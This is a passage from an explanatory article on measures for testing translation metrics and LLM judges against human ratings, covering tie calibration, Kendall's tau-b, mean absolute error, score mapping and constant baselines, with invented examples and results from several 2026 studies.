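As a correction, Deutsch and colleagues propose tie calibration, which treats small differences in a metric's scores as ties. The procedure chooses the threshold that gives the metric its highest acc_eq. Each metric gets its own threshold because metrics use different scales.

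The search starts with a threshold of zero, where only equal scores count as ties. The tester sorts all the pairs by the size of the difference between the metric's two scores, then raises the threshold to each difference in turn, which turns more pairs into ties. When a pair becomes a tie, it changes from wrong to right if the humans had tied it, changes from right to wrong if the metric had ordered it correctly, and stays wrong if the metric had ordered it wrongly. The tester updates acc_eq at each step and keeps the threshold that gives the highest acc_eq. Thresholds between the observed differences don't need testing, because no pair changes there.

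For m2, whose scores run from 0 to 5, the search goes as follows:

| Threshold | New ties that match a human tie | Correct orders lost | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 6/15 = 0.40 |

The best threshold for m2 is 1 or 2, which raises its acc_eq from 0.60 to 0.67. Metric m1 already has the right ties, so its best threshold is 0 and its acc_eq stays at 0.93. In this example, calibration closes only a small part of the gap between the two metrics, because the scores of m2 are evenly spaced and nothing in them indicates that the first four outputs are equally good.

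The last row of the table is the constant metric again, because a threshold of 5 ties every pair. A large enough threshold does this to any metric, so calibrated acc_eq can't be lower than the humans' tie rate on the same data. On the English–German ratings, that rate is 0.534, so calibrated scores range from 0.534 to 1. A score of 0.56 therefore shows very little ability to judge translation quality, even though the metric gets 56% of pairs right.

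Calibration also needs human ratings, and the tester normally uses the same ratings to choose the threshold and calculate the result. The result therefore shows how well the metric could do with an ideal threshold, which someone comparing two new translations doesn't have. A threshold chosen on an earlier dataset may not suit a new one with better systems, where human ratings tie more often.

Because calibration depends on the distances between scores, acc_eq is less independent of scale than tau-b. Squaring a metric's scores, for example, increases differences at the top relative to differences at the bottom, so a single fixed threshold produces different ties. The effect can be very small in practice, as it was for the rank-normalised COMET-22 scores at WMT 2025.

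The resulting ties can be inconsistent. With a threshold of 1, m2 ties the fourth output with the fifth and the fifth with the sixth, but ranks the sixth above the fourth. The procedure can only add ties, so it can't help a metric that already has too many.

### One metric in first, sixth and fifteenth place

Deutsch and colleagues ranked the metrics on the 2022 English–German data under several of these measures. GEMBA-GPT-4 came first under tau-b, 15th under WMT's 2010 formula and sixth under acc_eq, although its scores and the human ratings did not change.

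The 2010 formula penalizes such a metric because it counts as a mistake every tie on a pair that humans ordered, and ignores every tie that the humans shared. Tau-b favors the metric because its ties shrink the denominator, and any segment where it gives all translations the same score drops out of its average. Metrics with decimal scores get neither benefit, and their tau-b cannot exceed about 0.69.

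Sixth place is the most believable of the three, because acc_eq uses the same pairs for every metric and calibration lets the other metrics tie as well. The placing still depends partly on the data, since a metric that ties a lot would do worse if there were fewer human ties.

WMT replaced tau with acc_eq as its main segment-level measure in 2023.

### LLM judges and ties in 2026

Tau-b remains common elsewhere, including in tests of LLM judges, which often give whole-number scores and so produce many ties. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at NTCIR, a series of evaluation campaigns based in Tokyo. Judges scored long research reports written by AI systems, with 16 reports for each of 40 questions. The organisers calculated tau-b within each question and averaged the results. They did the same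 for a pairwise accuracy that uses the formula of acc_eq without calibration.

For the overall scores of the best entries, the two measures are interchangeable. The winning team, RSLIR, had an accuracy of 0.7796 and a tau-b of 0.5592, which is exactly 2 × 0.7796 − 1, as expected when nothing ties. The picture is different for readability, one of the four qualities that the judges had to score separately:

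| Judge | tau-b | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SCUNLP | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (baseline) | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| RSLIR | 0.28 | 0.63 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 is ahead of RSLIR on tau-b but far behind on accuracy. The other judges' results imply that the humans tied almost no pairs here. DeepSeek's two scores would then mean that it tied roughly 37% of the pairs, ordered 44% correctly and ordered 19% wrongly. If it had broken its ties at random, its accuracy would have risen to about 0.63 and its tau-b would have fallen to about 0.26, slightly below RSLIR's. These figures are rough because they treat averages over questions as if they came from one large set of pairs, but they suggest that DeepSeek's ties explain both its lead on tau-b and its low accuracy.

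Some teams designed their scoring to avoid ties. SCUNLP, the best entry on readability, scored around twenty criteria separately and combined the results with weights, which produced continuous scores without ties. According to Chen and colleagues, that team considered ties a major source of error for judges that give one overall score. Another team, TMUHLLA, used a second set of scores only to break exact ties in the first.

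### The IWSLT 2026 speech translation track

In IWSLT's 2026 track, metrics had to score German and Chinese translations of spoken English without a reference, using either the audio or a transcript. The organisers calculated tau-b among the translations of each source segment, then averaged the results over segments.

They describe this as a measure of how well a metric can select the best translation of a source. Tau-b measures that only loosely, because it weights every pair equally. With four translations, as in the track's development data, there are six pairs. A metric that swaps the best two and orders the rest correctly gets 0.67 even though it selects the wrong translation, while one that selects the best translation but reverses the other three gets 0.

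Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *HydraQE*, report the organisers' test results for the baselines and for their own entry, a metric that takes the audio as input:

| Metric | Input | English–German | English–Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HydraQE | audio | 0.248 | 0.335 | 0.291 |
| CometKiwi | transcript | 0.237 | 0.333 | 0.285 |
| SpeechQE | audio | 0.221 | 0.233 | 0.227 |
| BLASER 2.0 | audio | 0.185 | 0.203 | 0.194 |
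| COMET-partial | transcript | 0.131 | 0.148 | 0.140 |

All of these values are low. If there were no ties, 0.291 would mean that the metric put about 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. If the human ratings contain ties, the metrics did somewhat better than this on the pairs that humans rated differently.

HydraQE's lead over CometKiwi is 0.006, or about 0.3 percentage points of pairs. However, CometKiwi had an advantage because, according to Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, it worked from correct transcripts, which are rarely available in practice. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, using the development data, which has about 5,560 rated segments. Replacing the human transcripts with automatic ones lowered CometKiwi's average tau-b from 0.346 to 0.286, a drop ten times as large as HydraQE's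 lead on the test data.

Züfle and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, as a judge. After they trained it on human ratings and gave it both the audio and the transcript, its average tau-b on the development data was 0.499, compared with 0.360 for HydraQE.

The same judge did badly on another test, where it had to score a translation with the correct grammatical gender for the speaker above one with the wrong gender. It succeeded in only 6% to 8% of cases, whereas a metric that ignored gender and never tied would succeed in about half. Züfle and colleagues counted ties as failures, so the most likely explanation is that the judge usually gave both translations the same score. The two translations in that test are almost identical, and the judge may tie less often on ordinary ones. If it ties often there too, part of its 0.499 comes from the smaller denominator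 and from segments that dropped out of the average, as with GEMBA-GPT-4.

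## What does mean absolute error measure?

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between a metric's scores and the human ratings. Unlike Pearson's r and tau-b, it depends on whether the scores themselves match the ratings. In the earlier example, the metric whose scores are all 40 points too low has r = 1 but an MAE of 40.

### The formula

For n outputs, where x is the metric's score for an output and y is the human rating:

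MAE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

The vertical bars drop the minus sign, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. In the invented table, the nine distances add up to 49 points, and dividing by nine gives the MAE of 5.4 from the first section.

MAE is measured in rating points. It is zero if every score equals its rating, and lower is better, unlike r and tau-b, for which higher is better. The upper limit depends on the rating scale. It is 100 for ratings from 0 to 100 and 5 for ratings from 0 to 5. MQM ratings have no lower limit, so MAE has no upper limit for them.

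One error of 20 points adds as much to MAE as four errors of 5 points. Extreme outputs therefore have less influence on MAE than on Pearson's r. But an MAE of 5 can mean that every score is 5 points off, or that one score in ten is 50 points off and the rest are exact.

### Mapping scores onto the human scale

Suppose humans rate a translation 80 out of 100, CometKiwi-XL scores it 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and MetricX-24 scores it 5 on an error scale from 0 to 25. The raw metric scores differ from the human score by 79.2 and 75 points, but only because the scales differ. If the tester multiplies the first score by 100 and converts the second with 100 − 4 × 5, both scores become 80 and the error is zero.

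Matching the ends of the scales often isn't enough, because many metrics use only part of their range. Suppose a metric that runs from 0 to 1 gives four outputs 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and humans rate them 40, 70, 60 and 90. The error depends heavily on the mapping:

| Mapping | Mapped scores | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 100 | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10 |
| Min-max | 0, 33, 67, 100 | 23.3 |
| Linear regression | 44, 58, 72, 86 | 8 |
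| Isotonic regression | 40, 65, 65, 90 | 2.5 |

Min-max mapping sends the metric's lowest observed score to the bottom of the human scale and its highest to the top. It needs no human ratings, but two extreme outputs determine the whole mapping. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, used it to compare metrics on language models' answers to 50 statistics questions, which humans had marked from 0 to 5. These are the results for the quality of the reasoning:

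| Metric | MAE | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.304 | 0.086 |
| BERTScore | 0.915 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek as judge | 0.787 | 0.210 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA as judge | 0.607 | 0.476 |

The human marks averaged about 3.95, so BLEU can only have an error of 3.3 if most of its mapped scores were near the bottom of the scale. This error reflects the mapping more than BLEU itself. BERTScore, which uses word vectors to compare the answer with a reference solution, has an error close to the DeepSeek judge's, although its ranking is almost unrelated to the humans' ranking.

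Linear regression fits the straight line with the smallest squared error. It corrects a constant offset and a wrong spread, and reverses the direction of a metric on which lower is better. Isotonic regression requires only that the mapped scores never fall as the metric's scores rise. Where the human ratings do fall, as with 70 and 60 above, it replaces them with their average.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a study of language models on hospital cases, used isotonic regression to adjust the scores of three LLM judges that were about 1 point stricter than expert panels on a scale from 1 to 5. It fitted a separate mapping for each judge and each of four qualities, using 300 expert-panel scores of the models' diagnoses and 30 of the hospital doctors' own. The average offset was then necessarily zero, because isotonic regression always reproduces the average of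 the ratings it was fitted to.

For this reason a tester has to fit the mapping on one set of ratings and calculate the error on another. The isotonic error of 2.5 in the small example comes from a mapping fitted on all four ratings, and it would probably be higher on new outputs. One solution is to split the data into several parts and map each part with a function fitted on the others, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) does for LLM judges. In *Self-supervised Speech Comparison for L2 Phone, Rhythm, and Intonation Scoring*, McIntosh, Smit and colleagues (2026) scored language learners' pronunciation and kept each speaker's recordings together in one part. Otherwise the mapping could have benefited from being fitted on other recordings by the same speaker.

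How flexible the mapping should be depends on how many human ratings are available. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. The two had about the same MAE with 100 human-rated examples, but the network had a lower MAE with 1,500.

### What calibration changes

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 calibration methods for LLM judges on five datasets with ratings from 1 to 5, and measured the error on the held-out 30% of the data. Their preferred method, quantile matching, replaces each judge score with the human rating at the same percentile. It lowered the median MAE from about 0.77 to 0.53 points. Across all methods, median tau-b was 0.450 both before and after calibration.

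A mapping that never decreases can change tau-b by creating ties. Subasic and colleagues write that tau-b must stay the same, since such a mapping can't reorder outputs. In the four-output example, however, tau-b rises from 0.67 for the raw scores to 0.91 after isotonic regression, which ties the only pair that the metric had in the wrong order. Subasic and colleagues' data show that the effect is usually small.

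Calibration can also change which judge looks better. Before calibration, the MAE of a small model, Qwen3.5-2b, was 0.082 higher than GPT-5's. After calibration, the gap averaged 0.197 across the calibration methods. Up to 20% of the small model's outputs were unreadable, which may explain part of the increase. The gap shrank for two medium-sized models, and one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, ended up within 0.023 of GPT-5.

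Whether to calibrate depends on how people will use the scores. If a publisher will apply the calibration, the test should include it. If teachers will read an LLM judge's marks as they stand, calibration hides the fault that MAE is meant to detect. After calibration by linear regression, the mean squared error on the data used for fitting equals the variance of the human ratings times (1 − r²), so ranking metrics by this error is the same as ranking them by the strength of their Pearson correlation.

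### Dividing by the length of the scale

An error of 0.5 points is large on a scale from 0 to 1 and negligible on a scale from 0 to 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides MAE by the difference between the highest and lowest possible ratings. Twelve people and six language models rated 150 items on three scales, and the paper compares the average human rating of each item with the models' average. The normalised error was 0.111 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.122 from 0 to 10 and 0.115 from 0 to 100. In rating points, these are errors of about 0.6, 1.2 and 11.5.

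This division only changes the unit. It doesn't correct an offset, work for open-ended scales like MQM, or account for how much of the scale the human ratings cover. On the scale from 0 to 5, the models' normalised error was lower for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions (0.085), than for ToxiGen, a set of statements to rate for toxicity (0.130). But their intraclass correlation with the humans, which compares the disagreement between raters with the differences between items, was worse on MT-Bench, at 0.517 compared with 0.862 on ToxiGen. Li and colleagues explain that the error can stay small even when a judge misses the differences between items.

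### The constant baseline

A program that ignores its input and always prints the same number can have a low MAE. The best number to print is the median of the human ratings. If more than half of the ratings lie on one side of the printed number, moving it slightly toward them reduces the error, because it gets closer to most of the ratings.

In the invented table, the median human rating is 75, and a baseline that always predicts 75 has an MAE of 9.4. The metric's MAE of 5.4 is 42% lower. Testers should always report this baseline, because a low error may only mean that the human ratings are close together.

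The mean is a weaker baseline than the median when the ratings are skewed. Suppose seven of ten translations have a perfect MQM score of 0 and the others have −1, −5 and −10. Predicting the median, 0, for every translation gives an MAE of 1.6, while predicting the mean, −1.6, gives 2.4.

In a 2015 WMT competition for predicting the quality of whole translated documents, the organisers found that predicting the average training score for every document gave about the same MAE as their baseline system. They attributed this to the labels, which were scores from the automatic metric METEOR. Graham, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Evaluation of Document-level Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, think MAE was the more likely cause, and point out that Pearson's r is undefined for a constant prediction.

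For 2016 the organisers built new labels from two rounds of editing. An editor first corrected each sentence on its own, then corrected the resulting document as a whole. The label was the amount of editing in the first round plus a multiple of the amount in the second. The organisers raised the multiplier step by step, and one of their two conditions for stopping was that the constant prediction had become clearly worse than the baseline system. They stopped at 13, so the labels depended mainly on the second round, which reflects context more than overall quality. When Graham, Ma and colleagues replaced the labels with direct assessments, the system in last place moved up to second. But none of the differences between the five systems was statistically significant, so the new order isn't reliable either.

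### Why shrinking the scores lowers the error

Squared error, which averages the squares of the distances, has the same weakness as MAE and is easier to analyse. It splits exactly into three parts:

mean squared error = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (sₘ − sₕ)² + 2sₘsₕ(1 − r)

Here sₘ and sₕ are the standard deviations of the metric's scores and the human ratings, calculated by dividing by n. The first part comes from a difference in averages, the second from a difference in spread, and the third from imperfect correlation. For the invented table, the three parts are 2.8, 6.3 and 33.3, which add up to a mean squared error of about 42.3. Most of this error comes from imperfect correlation, so shifting or stretching the scores could remove only a little of it.

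The third part also contains sₘ, so a weakly correlated metric can have a lower error if its scores vary less. For a fixed r above zero, the squared error is lowest when the standard deviation of the metric's scores is r times that of the human ratings. The next table shows this for a metric with r = 0.3 whose mean matches the human mean, when the human ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The last column assumes normally distributed errors, for which MAE is about 0.8 times the square root of the mean squared error.

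| Standard deviation of the metric's scores | Mean squared error | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the same as the humans' | 560 | 18.9 |
| 6, the best for r = 0.3 | 364 | 15.2 |
| 0, a constant | 400 | 16.0 |

When its scores have the same spread as the human ratings, the metric has a higher MAE than a constant score. This happens whenever r is below 0.5, as it was even for XCOMET on the 2024 English–German data. Shrinking the metric's scores towards the mean lowers its MAE by almost a fifth but doesn't make it better at telling good translations from bad ones. Even then, its MAE is only 0.8 points lower than the constant's.

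In *Improving Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Graham (2015) criticised error measures because systems that score translations without a reference could score better by predicting summary statistics of the human labels, such as their average, or by keeping the variance of their predictions low. Graham proposed Pearson's r instead, which neither method can raise, and used it to reanalyse parts of WMT's 2013 and 2014 competitions. The reanalysis separated the systems more clearly and identified outright winners.

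Shrinking scores toward the average is sometimes justified, because when a metric captures little about a translation's quality, a score near the average is the best guess at its rating. But if the metric is used to filter out translations below a fixed score, shrinking can cause almost all the good ones to be rejected. If human ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, about 16% of translations are rated 80 or more. The metric with the lowest error in the table would give such a score to fewer than one translation in 2,000.

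One way to make error comparable across datasets is to divide it by the spread of the human ratings instead of the length of the scale. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang et al., 2026) does this for a GPT-5.5 judge that scores web applications, dividing the root mean squared error by the standard deviation of the human scores. A judge that always gave the mean human score would get 1, and the GPT-5.5 judge got 0.631. Given its Pearson correlation of 0.807 with the human scores, the best linear rescaling would lower this only to about 0.59, so little of its error came from using the scale differently from the human raters.

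### Signed bias

Signed bias is the average error with the plus and minus signs left in. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of LLM judges, reports it alongside MAE:

bias = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive bias means that the metric's scores are too high on average, and a negative bias means that they are too low. MAE can't be smaller than the size of the bias, and the two are equal only if no errors go in opposite directions. The metric that is always 40 points too low has a bias of −40, and adding 40 to each of its scores removes the error.

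MAE can be high even when bias is low. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), five judges scored answers that human experts had also marked. Grok 4.3 had a bias of only +2.01 percentage points but the highest MAE, 13.03. Subtracting 2.01 from every score couldn't bring its MAE below 11.02. GPT-5.4 had the lowest MAE, 10.21, with a bias of −1.12. Neither judge was consistently strict or generous, so their errors are mostly scatter that a constant correction can't remove.

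A small overall bias can also hide larger ones. In the invented table, the overall bias is +1.7 points, but it is zero for Systems A and B and +5 for System C, the weakest. Shrunken scores produce this pattern because they are too high for bad outputs and too low for good ones. The tester can see it by plotting a calibration curve, which divides the scale into bins and compares the metric's average with the humans' average in each.

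### Marks and thresholds: the physics study

When people use a score as a mark, its distance from the correct mark matters directly. A student who deserves 65 and gets 50 isn't helped by everyone else losing 15 points too.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 as markers of physics work. They also averaged the models' marks to form a "committee". The models marked answers to 771 university exam questions and 1,151 school and textbook questions, 55 scripts of five short essays each, and 1,400 scientific plots. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the exam, school and textbook questions, so those results may not carry over to real students.

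For the school and textbook questions, the models marked each answer three times, once without a solution, once with the correct solution and once with a deliberately false one. The table gives the committee's MAE as a fraction of the marks available, and the Spearman correlation between the committee's marks and the human marks.

| Solution supplied | Fractional MAE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.849 |
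| Correct | 0.083 | 0.885 |
| False | 0.316 | 0.772 |

The false solution increased the error by a factor of 2.5, while the correlation fell only moderately. Someone who looked only at how the answers were ranked might have considered the marking acceptable, even though the models were marking down correct answers because they didn't match the false solution.

Humans gave full marks to 56.6% of the answers, so full marks is the median and therefore the constant guess with the lowest mean absolute error. The average human mark was 61.6%, so a baseline that gives every answer full marks has an error of 0.384. With false solutions, GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.381 and Grok 4.1 had 0.384, about the same as this baseline, although their Spearman correlations were above 0.6.

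Five people marked each essay out of 100. The marks averaged 66.3, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The models marked the essays first without guidance, then with the guidance the human markers had used, and finally with the same guidance plus five marked examples.

| Help given to the models | Average mark | Standard deviation | Committee's MAE | Committee's Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.42 | 0.088 |
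| Guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.86 | −0.044 |
| Guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.16 | 0.034 |

The examples cut the error by three quarters but did not improve the order. The models had learned which marks were typical and gave marks closer to the middle, which reduces the first two parts of the squared error but leaves r near zero.

The committee's MAE of 3.16 is not directly comparable with the 6.84 points by which two human markers differed on average, because the committee was measured against the average of five markers, which is much less noisy than a single marker. The human markers also hardly agreed on how to rank the work, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.054. If their marks follow a normal distribution, a rough calculation from these figures suggests that always awarding 66 would have an MAE of about 2.3, lower than the committee's.

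On the plots, Gemini's total marks were closest to the humans', with an MAE of 4.2 out of 70 against 6.6 for Claude. Claude's ranking matched the humans' more closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.909 against 0.881. Gemini would be the better choice for awarding marks, since the human markers differed from one another by 2.4 to 5.2 and its error was within that range.

MAE also has the advantage of being a plain average, so a tester can work out how much of it comes from any group of outputs. Yeadon and colleagues used this to decide which answers a human should check. On the school and textbook questions marked without a solution, the 20% of answers on which the models disagreed most accounted for 59% of the committee's total error. If humans marked those answers, the committee's error on the rest would be 0.065, compared with 0.127 on all the answers. The method didn't work for the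 essays, where more disagreement between the models went with slightly smaller errors.

MAE is only a rough guide when a metric's scores are used with a pass mark or a filter, because an error matters only if it moves an output across the cutoff. With a cutoff of 85, scoring a translation 97 instead of 87 does no harm, but scoring one 84 instead of 86 wrongly rejects it. A tester who knows the cutoff can count the wrong decisions instead.

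## Why can the three measures pick different winners?

Pearson's r, tau-b and MAE depend on different properties of a metric's scores, so each can rank a different metric first on the same data. In the invented example below, humans and three metrics score five translations from 0 to 100.

| Translation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 10 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Metric A | 0 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
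| Metric B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 50 |
| Metric C | 70 | 72 | 68 | 70 | 71 |

The five translations form ten pairs, and the humans tied none of them.

| Metric | Pearson's r | Concordant | Discordant | Tied by metric | tau-b | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 / √(9 × 10) = 0.53 | 30 |
| B | 0.54 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 / √(10 × 10) = 1.00 | 50 |
| C | 0.04 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 / √(9 × 10) = 0.11 | 20.6 |

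Metric A has the highest r because it scores the one bad translation, translation 1, far below the others. The human rating of translation 1 is 52 points below the average rating, and A's score for it is 32 points below A's average. The product of those deviations, 1,664, is about three quarters of the numerator of r, which is 2,180. When r is computed on only the four better translations, A's falls to 0.32 and B's rises to 0.80.

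Metric B has the highest tau-b because it puts all ten pairs in the right order. Its r is lower because the gaps between its scores don't match those between the human ratings. The largest gap in the human ratings is between translations 1 and 2, while the largest gap in B's scores is between translations 4 and 5. B also has the highest error, since all its scores are too low, most of them by more than 50 points.

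Metric C has the lowest error because it scores everything close to 70, which is within 20 points of four of the five human ratings. Its scores don't distinguish the translations, and it gives the bad one 70. A program that always printed 70, the median human rating, would have an MAE of 20, lower than all three metrics.

B is the metric to use for selecting the best of the five translations, because only B scores translation 5 highest. A is the safest choice for filtering out the bad translation, because any cutoff between 0 and 30 works. B also scores that translation lowest, but only one point below the next lowest. C has the lowest error but is useless for both tasks.

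### How r and tau-b weigh the same pairs

The definition of r in terms of averages hides how closely it is related to tau-b. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give one formula that covers both:

Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / √(Σ aᵢⱼ² · Σ bᵢⱼ²)

Pearson's r and Kendall's tau-b can both be written as Σab / √(Σa² Σb²), where the sums run over all pairs of outputs. If a is the difference between the metric's scores for the two outputs and b is the difference between their human ratings, the result is Pearson's r. If a and b are only the signs of those differences (+1, −1, or 0 for a tie), the result is Kendall's tau-b, which equals the original tau when there are no ties.

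For metric A, the numerator of this formula for r is 10,900. The four pairs that include translation 1 contribute 10,500 of it, and the other six contribute 400. Each of A's two discordant pairs subtracts only 100, because the scores in each pair differ by 10 points and so do the ratings. In the numerator of tau-b, these two pairs cancel two of the seven concordant pairs.

### Converting the scores can change the winner

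Metric A's high error comes mostly from its scale, since its scores average 32 and the human ratings average 62. Linear regression corrects this by multiplying each score by 1.473 and adding 14.86. A's MAE then falls from 30 to 10.9, while its r and tau-b stay the same. This fit uses the test data, so 10.9 probably understates A's error on new data.

A fair comparison should convert the scores of all three metrics in the same way. The table gives each metric's MAE without conversion, after linear regression, and after isotonic regression, which allows any mapping that never falls as the score rises.

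| Conversion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | 20.6 |
| Linear regression | 10.9 | 18.2 | 22.2 |
| Isotonic regression | 6 | 0 | 23.3 |

Each row has a different winner. Linear regression removes differences in offset and scale, which do not affect r, and A wins as it did under r. Isotonic regression also removes the effect of any rising curve, which does not affect tau-b, and B wins. C's error increases slightly after both conversions because they minimise squared error rather than absolute error.

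These fits also use the test data, which benefits isotonic regression most. With it, any metric that orders the segments perfectly gets an error of 0 on the ratings used for the fit.

### What each measure ignores

The next table lists changes to a metric's scores and whether each measure registers them.

| Property | Example of a change | Pearson's r | tau-b | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Add 10 to every score | ignores | ignores | registers |
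| Scale | Double every score | ignores | ignores | registers |
| Curvature | Square every positive score | registers | ignores | registers |
| Gap size | Move one score without passing or tying another | registers | ignores | registers |
| Order | Swap the scores of two outputs | registers | registers | sometimes ignores |

A single change can improve one measure and worsen another. If metric B gave translation 5 a score of 5 instead of 50, its scores would be evenly spaced and its r would rise from 0.54 to 0.91, slightly above A's. Its tau-b would stay at 1. Its MAE would rise from 50 to 59, because the new score is further from the human rating of 90.

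The last row of the table needs more explanation. Metric A gives translation 4 a score of 50 and translation 5 a score of 40, but the human ratings are 80 and 90. Swapping the metric's two scores corrects their order and raises its r to 0.95 and its tau-b to 0.74, but leaves its MAE at exactly 30. Both scores are below both human ratings, so the swap adds 10 points to the error on translation 4 and removes 10 from the error on translation 5. A metric that is consistently too harsh or too generous can put many pairs of translations in the wrong order without any effect on its MAE.

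Yeadon and colleagues use a more extreme example to argue that a marker can match the spread of human marks, and so satisfy MAE, without ranking anything correctly. Five students deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks, but a marker awards these marks in reverse order. The average and spread match those of the deserved marks, but Spearman's correlation (Pearson's r calculated on ranks) is −1.

However, this reversal does produce a high MAE of 4.8 marks, twice what the marker would get by giving everyone 16. A reversal is harder to detect from MAE when the correct marks are close together. If they ran from 15 to 17 in steps of half a mark, reversing them would produce an error of only 1.2 marks, which could look like good marking.

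### Why r and tau-b values are on different scales

Both correlations run from −1 to 1, but the values in between don't mean the same thing. The table below converts r to tau with the earlier formula for normally distributed scores without ties, tau = (2/π) · arcsin(r). *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) calls this formula Greiner's relation. The last column gives the share of pairs in the right order.

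| Pearson's r | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 56% |
| 0.40 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |

An r of 0.80 and a tau of 0.59 therefore represent the same strength of agreement. A metric with a published tau-b of 0.55 may be slightly better than one with an r of 0.75, because a tau of 0.55 corresponds to an r of 0.76.

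The conversion fails when the scores are far from normally distributed. For metric A, an r of 0.91 would imply a tau of 0.73, but the actual tau-b is 0.53. For metric B, an r of 0.54 would imply a tau of 0.37, but the actual tau-b is 1. No one can reliably convert a published r into a tau-b without the underlying scores.

If tau-b is much lower than the formula predicts, a few extreme outputs may be raising r, as with A. If tau-b is much higher, the relation may be curved, or an oddly spaced score may be lowering r, as with B. Ties also lower tau-b, so a tester should count them before drawing either conclusion.

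### BERTScore and COMET on translations of Galen

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Ten came from an expository work with two published English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English.

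At least two experts marked the errors in each of the 60 translations and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their score starts at 100 and subtracts 1, 5 or 25 points for each minor, major or critical error per 100 words. These are the results for four of the seven metrics, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Metric | Pearson's r | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.75 [0.62, 0.85] | 0.43 [0.20, 0.62] |
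| COMET | 0.60 [0.41, 0.74] | 0.51 [0.30, 0.68] |
| METEOR | 0.53 [0.32, 0.69] | 0.26 [0.01, 0.48] |
| BLEU-4 | 0.45 [0.22, 0.63] | 0.42 [0.18, 0.61] |

BERTScore has a higher Pearson correlation than COMET but a lower Spearman correlation. Its tau-b, calculated from the published scores of each translation, is also lower, at 0.30 compared with 0.37 for COMET.

BERTScore's lead on Pearson depends on six translations. Two passages from the drug book are full of rare names for minerals and plants, and all three language models failed on both, with human scores from 0 to 66. BERTScore scores these six translations below the other 54. COMET separates them less well. It gives 75.6 to one of the six that has a human score of 25, and 75.3 to a translation of another passage that has a human score of 97.

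The six translations account for about 85% of the numerator of BERTScore's r. Without them, r is 0.26 for BERTScore and 0.31 for COMET. The six have less effect on Spearman's correlation and tau-b because both depend only on the order of the scores.

BERTScore leads on Pearson because it was better at detecting complete failures, which strongly affect r. Those failures came from only two passages, so BERTScore might do less well on others.

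COMET's lead on Spearman is weaker evidence, because the difference is 0.08 and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. Within the drug book, BERTScore leads on both Pearson (0.85 to 0.62) and Spearman (0.71 to 0.65). The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat the 60 translations as independent even though each passage appears three times.

Mean absolute error would add little unless the metric scores were first converted to the scale of the human scores. BLEU-4 averages about 25 on these translations and the human scores average about 88, so BLEU-4's MAE would be at least 62 points. The error would be that large mostly because good translations rarely repeat the exact wording of a reference.

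### Two local LLM judges

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* compares two LLM judges small enough to run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-2, a small language model, gave three answers to each of 100 questions, and nine people and both judges scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100. The human ratings were unusually consistent, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of annotators, so noise in them explains little of the disagreement with the judges.

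| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.275 [0.145, 0.405] | 0.340 [0.178, 0.491] |
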